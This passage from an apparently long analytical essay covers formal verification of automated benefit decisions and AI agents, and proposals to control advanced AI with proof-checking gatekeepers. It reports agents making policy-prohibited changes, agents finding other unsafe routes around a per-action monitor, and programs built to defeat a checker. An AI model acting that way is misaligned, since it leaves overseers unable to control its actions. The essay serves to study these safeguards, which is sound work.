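The test cases came from 50 published appeal hearing decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The original files were not available, so Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used the hearing decisions to reconstruct the facts and the county's decision and explanation.

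In one case from 2020, San Diego County ended the benefit of a man who lived alone. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41. The income limit in the encoded case was $2,082. The solver found the explanation consistent with the rule. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed the decision to "eligible" and kept the explanation, the solver returned "inconsistent" and identified the income rule as the source of the conflict.

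The solver started from the total income, which was the disputed part. The man accepted the amounts but testified that he had been told his unemployment benefit would not count. Without it, he would have been far below the limit. The hearing decision cited a regulation that counts unemployment benefit as income, but the solver did not check whether the benefit should count.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla ran each of the 50 cases twice, once with the real decision and once with the decision reversed. The solver gave the expected verdict every time in four categories, and nine times out of ten for student status. They report an overall accuracy of 0.977. The system was less reliable at identifying which legal provision was at fault, which a claimant would need to know for an appeal. Its F1 score, which falls when the system names wrong provisions or misses the right one, ranged from 0.51 for income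 to 0.83 for citizenship. One difficulty is that several sets of rules can explain the same conflict.

The high accuracy is less impressive because every inconsistent case came from reversing a decision. Most readers would notice that "your income is too high" is no reason to approve a claim. Real notices go wrong in less obvious ways. For example, Tennessee's letters stated that TennCare had considered other kinds of coverage, and that statement was consistent with the refusal.

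A wrong refusal could also pass the check. If the San Diego man's total income had been only $1,000, the income rule would not have applied to him, and a refusal would have been consistent with it. The solver could catch the mistake if the encoding included, as a separate claim, the county's statement that his income was over the limit. It could also catch the mistake by testing whether the refusal follows from the rules, as AWS's "valid" result requires.

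One of the published rules appears to be mistranslated. The regulation requires students to meet at least one exemption in order to be eligible:

```
Published rule    student ⇒ has an exemption
Regulation        student AND no exemption ⇒ not eligible
```

The published rule implies that every student has an exemption, so the solver would mark even a correct refusal as inconsistent. Student status was the only category with wrong verdicts, although this rule may not have caused them.

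Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla stress that a verdict of "inconsistent" means there is a problem with the explanation, which doesn't show that the decision was wrong. A county might cite excess income for someone who is under the limit but ineligible because they live in another county. The person deserves a correct notice, but the refusal would stand. The check is still useful because the notice is often all a claimant has to argue against. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also acknowledge that their rules leave out discretion and open-ended standards, and that they have not tested the system inside an agency.

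### Wrong translations with the right verdict

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) classifies errors in translating language into logic, drawing partly on a study of 604,000 wrong translations by human students. Four of its categories would look like this in the heating supplement, where an income of £200 or more means no payment:

| Error | Faulty translation |
|---|---|
| Reversed implication | If there is no payment, the income is £200 or more |
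| Wrong negation | If the income is below £200, there is no payment |
| Omission | Nothing about live-in carers |
| Fabrication | A limit on savings that the statute does not contain |

Colorado's programmers made the last kind of error without any help from AI when they added an asset limit for breast cancer patients.

Some translation errors are easy to find because the program does not run. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a small test of a model from January 2024. The model called a function that did not exist, which was obvious at once. Three of its other translations ran and looked plausible but were wrong, and nobody noticed until the paper was being prepared.

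Checking the solver's verdict on a few cases may not reveal such errors. If a model writes "income above 200" where the statute has "200 or more", Hale's £180 gives the same result under both versions. Only a person with exactly £200 would be treated differently. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, collected 950 language-model translations. In 260 of them, the solver returned the expected verdict although the translation was not logically equivalent to the reference version.

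Singh and colleagues trained a language model to detect these cases from the original text and the translation. Given one correct and one faulty translation, it ranks the correct one higher about 96 per cent of the time. An agency could use the model's scores to choose which translations to send to a lawyer, but the scores are estimates. They also measure agreement with a reference translation, which may reflect only one possible reading of the text.

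*FOL-Proof* (2026) tries to certify the translation itself. It derives possible readings of a sentence by linguistic analysis and checks whether the model's version is equivalent to one of them. The certificate depends on every derived reading being admissible. Even then, a legal sentence may have several readings with different consequences. In the Universal Credit case, two British courts disagreed about the words "based on", and a method that accepts any admissible reading could certify either court's version.

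### Language models as authors of benefit rules

Between June 2024 and February 2025, researchers at Georgetown University tested how well language models could turn benefit policy into code. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* summarises four experiments, which covered food benefits and Medicaid in seven states and mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Answer questions about eligibility | Better on one condition at a time than on all of them at once |
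| Summarise official policy documents | Mostly accurate, but often incomplete or partly irrelevant |
| Fill in a template with a state's rules | Without the documents, every income and asset limit was wrong, while citizenship and work rules were all correct |
| Write a program that decides eligibility | Wrong results from a simple request, partly correct results from detailed instructions |

In the third task, the model did well on rules that tend to be the same everywhere but failed on figures that differ between states. Giving it the policy documents largely fixed this. People still had to write the template, because the model's results were unreliable when it chose which rules to extract.

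For the fourth task, the researchers also tried turning the policy into a summary, the summary into logic and the logic into code, but the resulting program did not run. Each stage used the output of the one before, so mistakes carried over, much as they do when a statute passes through an agency's policy staff, analysts and programmers.

Newer models do much better, at least on tax forms. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn American tax forms and their instructions into a program and tested it on returns that accountants had written. GPT-6's first program calculated 95 per cent of the returns correctly. When GPT-6 worked out the returns without writing a program, it got 38 per cent right, or 66 per cent with web search. This is good evidence for having a model write the rules once rather than decide each case itself.

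Han and colleagues then corrected the programs using a separate set of worked returns that gave the right value for every line. After this, GPT-6's program got all the test returns right. Claude Opus 5.5's program improved from 52.5 to 85 per cent with the same method, and to 95 per cent with a simpler one in which the model debugged its own program.

Tax forms are easier to translate than statutes because officials have already interpreted the law and written instructions for ordinary taxpayers. An agency would also need worked cases as detailed as these returns. Han and colleagues note that agreement on a finite set of returns does not show that the program is right for every taxpayer.

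Some published success rates count code as a success if it follows the grammar of the programming language, even if it states the wrong rule. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1 wrote syntactically valid Catala code for French tax law 88.8 per cent of the time.

The answers used for grading can be wrong too. Researchers usually compare a model's rules with answers from someone who has read the same law, so both may contain the same misreading. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) instead used 10,901 annual disclosures in which listed Korean companies stated whether they counted as small or medium-sized. Bae's hand-written rule matched 83 to 86 per cent of them. Adding a transitional provision from outside the main text of the law raised this to 89 to 90 per cent.

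Bae also had four language models write the rules. Giving the models the right provisions appeared to help more when Bae graded the results against the hand-written rule than against the companies' disclosures. Part of that difference comes from how Bae designed the comparison, but the difference still supports the warning that grading against one's own reading can overstate success. Australia's employment department had this problem when it tested its payment software against business rules that contained the same error as the software.

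Independent records are useful only if the people who made them applied the law correctly. Testing a model against Michigan's 2014 fraud findings would give it a high score for repeating MiDAS's mistakes.

### What Amazon's 99 per cent measures

A company using AWS's Automated Reasoning checks uploads a policy document. The service extracts rules from it and compares a chatbot's answers with those rules. AWS's December 2024 announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)*, says such tools are "not guessing or predicting accuracy". For the full launch, AWS published *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), which does not define the figure in its title. A shorter AWS announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), describes the figure as accuracy "at detecting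 correct responses from LLMs" (large language models).

A technical paper by the service's developers gives a more precise measure. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, report a *soundness* of over 99 per cent, defined as:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

They tested 563 pairs of questions and answers three times each, using policies that nobody had corrected by hand. At the strictest setting, the results were:

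| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Answer was valid | 169 | 962 |
| Answer was not valid | 10 | 548 |

The service made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4 per cent. But it approved only 14.9 per cent of the valid answers, and 10 of its 179 approvals, about one in 18, were wrong. A service that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100 per cent, which is why An and colleagues also report the share of valid answers approved. If the launch figure refers to soundness, "detecting correct responses" is a misleading description of it.

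An and colleagues defend their choice of measure by arguing that the operator of a busy chatbot wants to know how often a customer will receive a wrong approval, and can have the chatbot revise the other answers or pass them to staff. That makes sense for an airline, but a benefits office with the same results would have to recheck about 85 per cent of its valid answers, and some claimants would wait longer for money they were owed.

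The service reduces translation errors by having several models translate the same text and using the solver to compare the results. In the test, requiring three translations to agree raised soundness from 98.4 to 99.4 per cent but cut the share of valid answers approved from 28 to 14.9 per cent. The confidence score is the proportion of translations that agree, so a misreading that all the models share does not lower it.

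An and colleagues spent several hours correcting the rules extracted from an airline's refund policy. In a test of 62 answers, wrong approvals then fell from two to none, and the share of valid answers approved rose from 25 to 45.5 per cent. About a third of the test answers had played no part in the corrections. The automatic translation had repeatedly missed exceptions stated elsewhere in the document. For example, it recorded that passengers get no refund if the flight operated and they did not travel, but did not exempt those whom the airline had refused to let board.

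AWS itself says that "the quality of validation results depends on how well a policy is defined" (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). One of the new tools changes a policy until it passes the customer's own tests, so the customer still has to know the right answers and think of the important cases.

A "valid" result also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim they can hand in homework late. The service might approve the claim if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service only reports its findings, and the customer's software decides whether to block the answer.

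### Guarantees that depend on a reviewed policy

AI agents can also take actions, such as cancelling an order or issuing a refund. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) present a system that checks each action against a formal policy before the action takes effect. They wrote the system in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and proved that any action LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy, given the evidence and history supplied to it. The proof covers every policy written in LeanGuard's policy language, so it does not have to be repeated for each action.

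Researchers tested LeanGuard on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. A language model drafted rules from the companies' written policies, and people reviewed and corrected them to produce a final set of 45. The AI agents made at least 33 changes that the formal policies prohibited when they ran without LeanGuard, and none when they ran with it.

Sankar and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on the reviewed specification and the trusted inputs. Errors or omissions in the formal policy are "not caught by the proofs". The software that reads the company's database must report its contents accurately, and every important action must go through the check. The proof does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of the customer's consent.

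The experiment also gives a rough idea of what these conditions leave out. The largest of the five language models used as agents also served as the judge, checking every agent's conversations, including its own, for breaches of the companies' original written policies. It flagged 9.7 per cent of conversations without LeanGuard and 6.5 per cent when LeanGuard also told agents why it had refused an action. Sankar and colleagues examined the 88 conversations still flagged. Some were the judge's mistakes. Others involved requirements missing from the formal policy or incorrect records of consent. Either can lead to a breach of the written policy without violating the theorem.

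*interwhen*, a system from Microsoft Research (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), has similar limits. It uses a language model to write a formal policy, programs that check compliance with it, and proofs that the programs match the policy, so people need to review only the formal policy. Its guarantee doesn't cover errors that a language model makes when it extracts the facts for a check.

LeanGuard blocks an action whenever the evidence required for it is missing. If Michigan had similarly required evidence of intent for every fraud finding, MiDAS could not have treated a failure to respond as proof of fraud. But applying the same default to payments would deny someone money because a field in their record was empty.

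## Proposals to certify advanced AI by proof

LeanGuard and similar systems check an AI agent's actions against one organisation's written policy. Some researchers hope to use proof for the much harder task of controlling AI systems more capable than the people who rely on them. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so an AI that nobody understands or trusts could search for the proof, and a short program that people do understand could check it.

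### The "only path" argument

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that people can be certain of controlling *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across most tasks, only if it is built with proofs of safety. Under their proposal, AI systems would discover useful knowledge and algorithms, then rewrite them as ordinary code that carries a machine-checkable proof of its own safety. A worldwide standard would require powerful hardware to block any code without such a proof. DNA synthesis machines would also need a proof of safety to run. People would control the specifications, with help from AI. AI could write the code and the proofs but never the proof checker, and one existing checker is only 300 lines long.

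Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument that no other path exists on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. From this theorem and the fact that a computer has a finite number of states, they infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one would use it.

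A controller with 10 bits of memory and no outside input has 1,024 possible states, so anyone can write down which state follows each one and check whether the machine ever reaches a forbidden state. The completed list either contains a path to a forbidden state, which is a violation, or proves that the machine never reaches one. But a machine with 300 bits has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a proof can exist that nobody could find or store. The proof also covers only a formal description of the machine and its surroundings. A safety property can have a valid proof and still fail if that description leaves out something relevant, as the designers of the radar station at Thule left out the moon.

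### Guaranteed safe AI

A year later, Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers in a broader proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes designs with three components: a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a *verifier*, which guarantees that the AI meets the specification in that world model. Every output must pass the verifier before it reaches the world. People in the field call this arrangement a *gatekeeper*.

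The guarantee can be a probability. For an AI system π, a specification S and a world model W, it has the form:

Pr(π violates S, according to W) ≤ p

A complete proof gives p = 0, but only according to W. For Ada Hale's heating supplement, S would require the agency to pay everyone who qualifies, and W would describe how the address register relates to the people who live in a flat. If W treats the register as always correct, the verifier can return p = 0 even when an error in the register leaves Hale without the money.

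Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of their levels:

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A simulator that a neural network has learned and nobody can interpret | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
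| Specification | A pool of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Doubt about the world model weakens a proof. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system will meet its specification in reality. With ε = 0.001, that is about 95 per cent for 50 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. One remedy is to approve the AI for a short period and verify it again before it continues. Another is to monitor the real world for signs that the model is wrong and keep a simpler backup system ready to take over.

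Few researchers claim that verifiability alone would make AI aligned. Dalrymple and colleagues want a portfolio that includes testing, and they note that a technical solution is not enough if people do not adopt it worldwide. Tegmark and Omohundro make the boldest claims for proof, but they too warn that no technical work will suffice if the first company to build superintelligence captures its government. For a proof to keep people safe without other protections, four premises would all have to be true:

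1. The specification captures what matters.
2. The world model is accurate enough.
3. Someone can find the proof and check it.
4. The responsible institution acts on the result.

### Writing down what matters

The rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is hard to state formally because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and their situation, and people disagree about borderline cases. An approximate definition may work until a capable system optimises for it and finds cases where the definition doesn't match real harm.

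Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that any fixed statement of human values will eventually fail because of three problems that make each other worse. Records of what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality conflict, and there is no common scale for weighing them. AI also changes the situations to which the values apply. For example, designers might require an assistant to get users' consent, defined as explicit approval. If users grow attached to the assistant and approve things they would otherwise have refused, the assistant meets the requirement but may no longer respect their autonomy.

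Spizzirri attributes the problem to specifications that are closed to revision, but accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. Australia's payment cancellations show that even a limited tool can fail this way, since Parliament changed one word of the law and nobody revised the software. Tegmark and Omohundro allow for revision by proposing formal rules for changing other rules, such as a voting procedure. Such rules would control who may change a specification, but someone would still have to notice that it needed changing.

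Translation is a more immediate difficulty. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the time. In another study, a monitor that applied rules to single actions blocked 94 per cent of the unsafe ones, but this did not make whole plans safe. The agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of their main findings at the lowest level, and newer models have done much better on some tasks, including the tax forms described in the previous section.

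Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many useful specifications are narrow. A specification might require that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens, or that AI hardware works only in a permitted location. Sometimes a whole system is easier to specify than its parts. For example, it is easier to formalise "avoid collisions" for a car than "recognise every pedestrian" for its camera software. AI could also look for cases where two draft specifications give different results and ask people which result they want. With the heating supplement, it might ask whether a pensioner with a live-in carer should be paid, and so reveal the missing exception.

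This is a good defence of proofs about narrow properties. But an AI that runs only on approved hardware could still deceive its users, so a collection of such proofs falls well short of alignment. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that human values do not provide a single stable target. Großmann considers it more plausible to use principles that come from a fair process than to look for one correct set of values, but points out that people would then have to agree on what a fair process is. Legislation is the established process for setting benefit rules, and it still produced regulations that cost some Universal Credit claimants money because of the date they were paid.

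### Modelling the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats that matter are physical. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. This did not guarantee that the rover would land safely or that its transistors would work. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent.

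Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm someone, a model would have to simulate years of activity in a human body's roughly 36 trillion cells. In 2022, an advanced simulation covered 20 minutes of activity in one very simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, also considers proofs that DNA is safe for humans far beyond current science. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the three-part framework just moves the problem, because developers must convince everyone that the world model is right, and would rather they examined the threats directly.

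A comment published with Dickson's article calls the article uncharitable, because Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested the easier task of blocking certain pathogens. But the proposals also include harder tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine biochemical design software that produces only designs "provably safe for humans", and Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection is strong against these harder tasks. It has little force against a machine that compares each order with a list, although such a machine would not recognise a dangerous sequence that is not on the list.

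A world model can also support a guarantee without being exact, as long as it allows for everything that might happen. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres from a car's path, and the model assumes only that people move at no more than 8 metres a second. Within two seconds the pedestrian can cover at most 16 metres. This proves that the car will not hit them in that time, wherever they walk. The proof fails if the person is actually riding a scooter at 12 metres a second. Near a crowded pavement, the same assumption might leave the car with no provably safe action except to stop.

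A benefit agency could treat its records with similar caution. If its model allows for an outdated register, an entry of two residents could mean that either one or two people live in Hale's flat. The verifier could then certify neither payment nor refusal, and someone would have to ask Hale. This would be better than how Robodebt handled missing payslips. But a car can usually stop safely, whereas a claimant goes without money while the agency makes enquiries.

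Dalrymple and colleagues give two more general replies. The first is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them where others can challenge them. The second is that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The first reply is persuasive, and the benefit cases support it, because Robodebt's assumption of steady earnings was easy to attack once people knew about it. The second is weaker, because an AI that plans successfully might predict the world with a neural network that no human can interpret. Its success would not show that people could write or audit an equally good model.

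### Finding and checking the proof

When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023, the best AI prover they cited could prove 82.6 per cent of the theorems in a standard collection, and fully automatic verification of software did not exist. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics, so finding proofs is much less of an obstacle. Dickson agreed in 2024 that AI would help find proofs, but expected major help with modelling and specification only from superhuman AI. That was too pessimistic about written rules, which language models can already turn into useful programs, but it may still be right about human biology.

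Making a system better at proving statements does not improve the specification or the world model. It may even make errors in them harder to notice, because a system that can prove almost any true statement will also prove useless ones, as some agents that Zhai and colleagues tested did.

Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too big for verification tools. Dalrymple and colleagues would avoid this problem by verifying what the AI proposes to do instead of the network. Tegmark and Omohundro would mostly replace neural networks with ordinary code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code could compete at the tasks machine learning does best, so some unverified systems would remain in use. Limiting AI to answering questions would not solve this either, since a user could ask for the best next action and have a robot carry out each answer.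 Hatfield-Dodds still wants formal verification as one of several approaches.

Software can confirm that a proof is valid, but Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or secret changes. Someone using a chatbot on a distant server cannot inspect the machine at all. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, but they list formal models of such hardware among the problems still to solve.

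### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several recent papers prove that certain kinds of verification are impossible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines a *universal alignment verifier* as an algorithm that decides, for any program, whether its behaviour belongs to a chosen set of safe behaviours. Rice's theorem, a classical result, implies that no such algorithm exists unless the set contains every possible behaviour or none.

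Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example in which the only rule is that a program must never open a safe:

```
for n = 4, 6, 8, ...
    if n is not the sum of two primes, open the safe
```

This program is safe if and only if every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. That is Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved. A programmer can replace the search with any other computation and have the program open the safe when it finishes. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program could therefore identify every computation that never finishes, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows is impossible. Violations are easier to confirm, because an unsafe program will open the safe if it runs for long enough. Two other rules are that a program must not reveal a secret and that it must eventually answer every request.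 For each of these, no method can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance.

If the question has a time limit of an hour, the gatekeeper can answer it by running the program in isolation for that long. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict about that program that arrives before the hour is up will be wrong.

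These theorems are about judging *every* program, but a gatekeeper can instead demand a proof and refuse any program that comes without one. An AI then gains nothing by submitting the Goldbach program, although the gatekeeper may be refusing a safe program. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can use a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, if a computable rule can separate the two groups. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, hard cases were rare and came mainly from programs designed to defeat the checker.

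Großmann summarises related results for neural networks. Checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for simple networks, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is undecidable for systems as expressive as a general programming language. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that restricted systems may be easy to verify. The results rule out a general procedure for certifying AI in open-ended use, but not a proof for a particular system that engineers have designed to be provable.

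The theorems also take the specification and the world model as given. They therefore concern only the search for proofs, and would apply even if both were perfect.

### ARIA's revised programme

The fourth premise, that institutions act on the result, has already caused difficulty for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. In early 2024, ARIA planned to use its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, whose first director was Dalrymple, to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

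In late 2025 ARIA cancelled a strand that would have developed specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million to tools for modelling and verification.

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 framework, has since become director. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA also reports that its earlier hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available has proved wrong. A gatekeeper cannot protect against a model that people can run without it.

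The narrower goal is more realistic. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a piloted helicopter. One possible demonstration for ARIA is a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems. Neither project requires a complete definition of human values.

As proofs become easier to produce, people also need to look for mistakes in different places. Ammann writes that as verification grows, the "trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people write specifications, find counterexamples and uncover hidden assumptions. The thesis also leaves open how far AI can help before developers must rely on the AI itself being aligned.

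Other planned research concerns legitimacy. A specification for an energy grid or a medical device contains choices about acceptable risk, and Ammann wants the people affected to have a say in them. Researchers are to study how groups with different preferences could deliberate and bargain over such choices, and how a proof could satisfy a regulator who took no part in producing it. The second topic includes Dickson's question of whether the proof describes the right machine. Ammann writes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". Legal advice had the same limit in Robodebt, where officials were advised against averaging before the scheme began but went ahead with it.

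The thesis raises the question of which institutions could keep such systems accountable and open to challenge once they are in use, but does not yet propose any.

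## Legal responsibility for rule-based automated decisions

ARIA's researchers are still asking which institutions could hold proof-based AI to account. Courts and legislatures have already faced a similar question about ordinary software that applies fixed rules, and their answers vary by area of law. The European Union's AI Act excludes most such software, data protection law covers it, and English criminal courts for years accepted records from such software as proof of theft.

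### The AI Act's definition of an AI system

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies only to systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. Recital 12, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the Act, excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025). The Act would probably not apply to Robodebt's averaging or Ada Hale's program.

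The Act classifies AI that assesses eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, so an agency that uses such AI has duties such as keeping records and providing human oversight. The Act imposes none of these duties on an agency that does the same job with fixed rules.

The exclusion exists because requirements about training data make no sense for an income limit that anyone can read, and because a broader definition might cover ordinary spreadsheets. But Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS each harmed large numbers of people by applying a bad rule, which requires no inference.

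The boundary is also hard to locate because recital 12 counts some logic-based techniques as AI. The European Commission tried to clarify the definition in its *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that these guidelines exclude systems based solely on human rules, but also describe AI systems as using "expert-defined rules" to make decisions. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, finds that they magnify the contradictions in the recital. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* objects to the guidelines' treatment of logistic regression, a simple statistical method for estimating probabilities. It argues that the method falls within the Act when an agency uses it to assess benefit claims.

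The line between AI and other software could be arbitrary, as the British Nationality Act program shows. The program applied a general inference procedure to stored rules, so it might well count as AI. A programmer could rewrite the same rules as a fixed series of tests, which probably would not count, although both programs would give every applicant the same answer. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, the guidelines are not binding and the Commission intends to update them.

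### Automated decisions under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions whether or not the software is AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of Hale's heating supplement would be such a decision. The article has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. The last exception matters most for benefit agencies, because a legislature can permit automatic refusals if the law contains suitable safeguards.

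Dividing the work between two organisations does not necessarily avoid Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Otherwise the woman could have been left without an explanation from either company, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA would have had no decision to explain. By the same reasoning, a government agency could not easily escape Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the computer recommends.

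In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. As the law firm Hogan Lovells notes, a complex description of the algorithm does not meet this standard. The court suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. For Hale, such an explanation might be:

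```
Residents = 2    refused
Residents = 1    £15 a week
```

If Hale's son has moved out, the explanation is enough for Hale, because it identifies the entry to correct. If the other resident is a carer, the explanation is accurate but could mislead, because it omits the statute's exception. An explanation of how a program works helps someone contest a legal error only if they can also find out what the law requires.

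The EU has not replaced Article 22. Hogan Lovells wrote in 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU digital law, might eventually clarify the rules on automated decisions but was unlikely to go as far as Britain. The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on the right to an explanation in April 2026.

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. People can ask for human intervention and contest a decision, while stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Stevens & Bolton report that draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, also addresses token oversight by requiring a human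 reviewer to understand the basis of the computer's output and have real authority to override it. The officers in Australia's payment cancellations, who considered only the recipient's excuse, would probably not have met that standard.

### Bank deposits and South Africa's grant

A constitution can give a court a stronger basis for rejecting the rule itself. South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It pays R370 (about US$23) a month. Regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases made the result of an automated check final. The software checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases for income.

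The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains the problem with the bank check in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Any deposit could count as income, even a temporary loan or money that the applicant had received for someone else. In a hypothetical case:

```
Rule      any deposit ⇒ income
Record    deposit of R500 (a loan from a sister)
Result    refused
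```

The bank's record is correct, and anyone could retrace the steps that led to the refusal. The error is the assumption that every deposit is income, which is false, like Robodebt's assumption that earnings were steady. An applicant who wanted to explain that a deposit was a loan also had to appeal online.

The government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million people. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. That fall of 10.4 million shows how many people a change in rules and procedure can affect at once. It is not a count of wrongful refusals, since some of those people may have had an income and others may never have completed the online form.

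The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the South African government to court in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. Sharon Pantellerisco lost her case in Britain partly because Parliament had approved the regulations that reduced her benefit, but the South African court could test the regulations against constitutional rights, so the government's approval did not protect them.

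Gaffley points out that the ruling does not make all automated decisions unlawful. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026.

### Horizon's accounts as proof of theft

The British Post Office used records from Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu and introduced from 1999, as evidence against people in criminal trials. Self-employed managers called subpostmasters ran most branches. When a branch held less cash than Horizon calculated it should, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud, false accounting and related offences in cases involving Horizon, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions.

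Horizon was unreliable. In one incident in 2015, at Dalmellington in Scotland, a subpostmaster tried to enter a cash delivery of £8,000. The screen seemed not to respond, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded a new delivery each time:

```
Cash delivered                         8,000
Cash recorded          4 × 8,000   =  32,000
Apparent shortfall                    24,000
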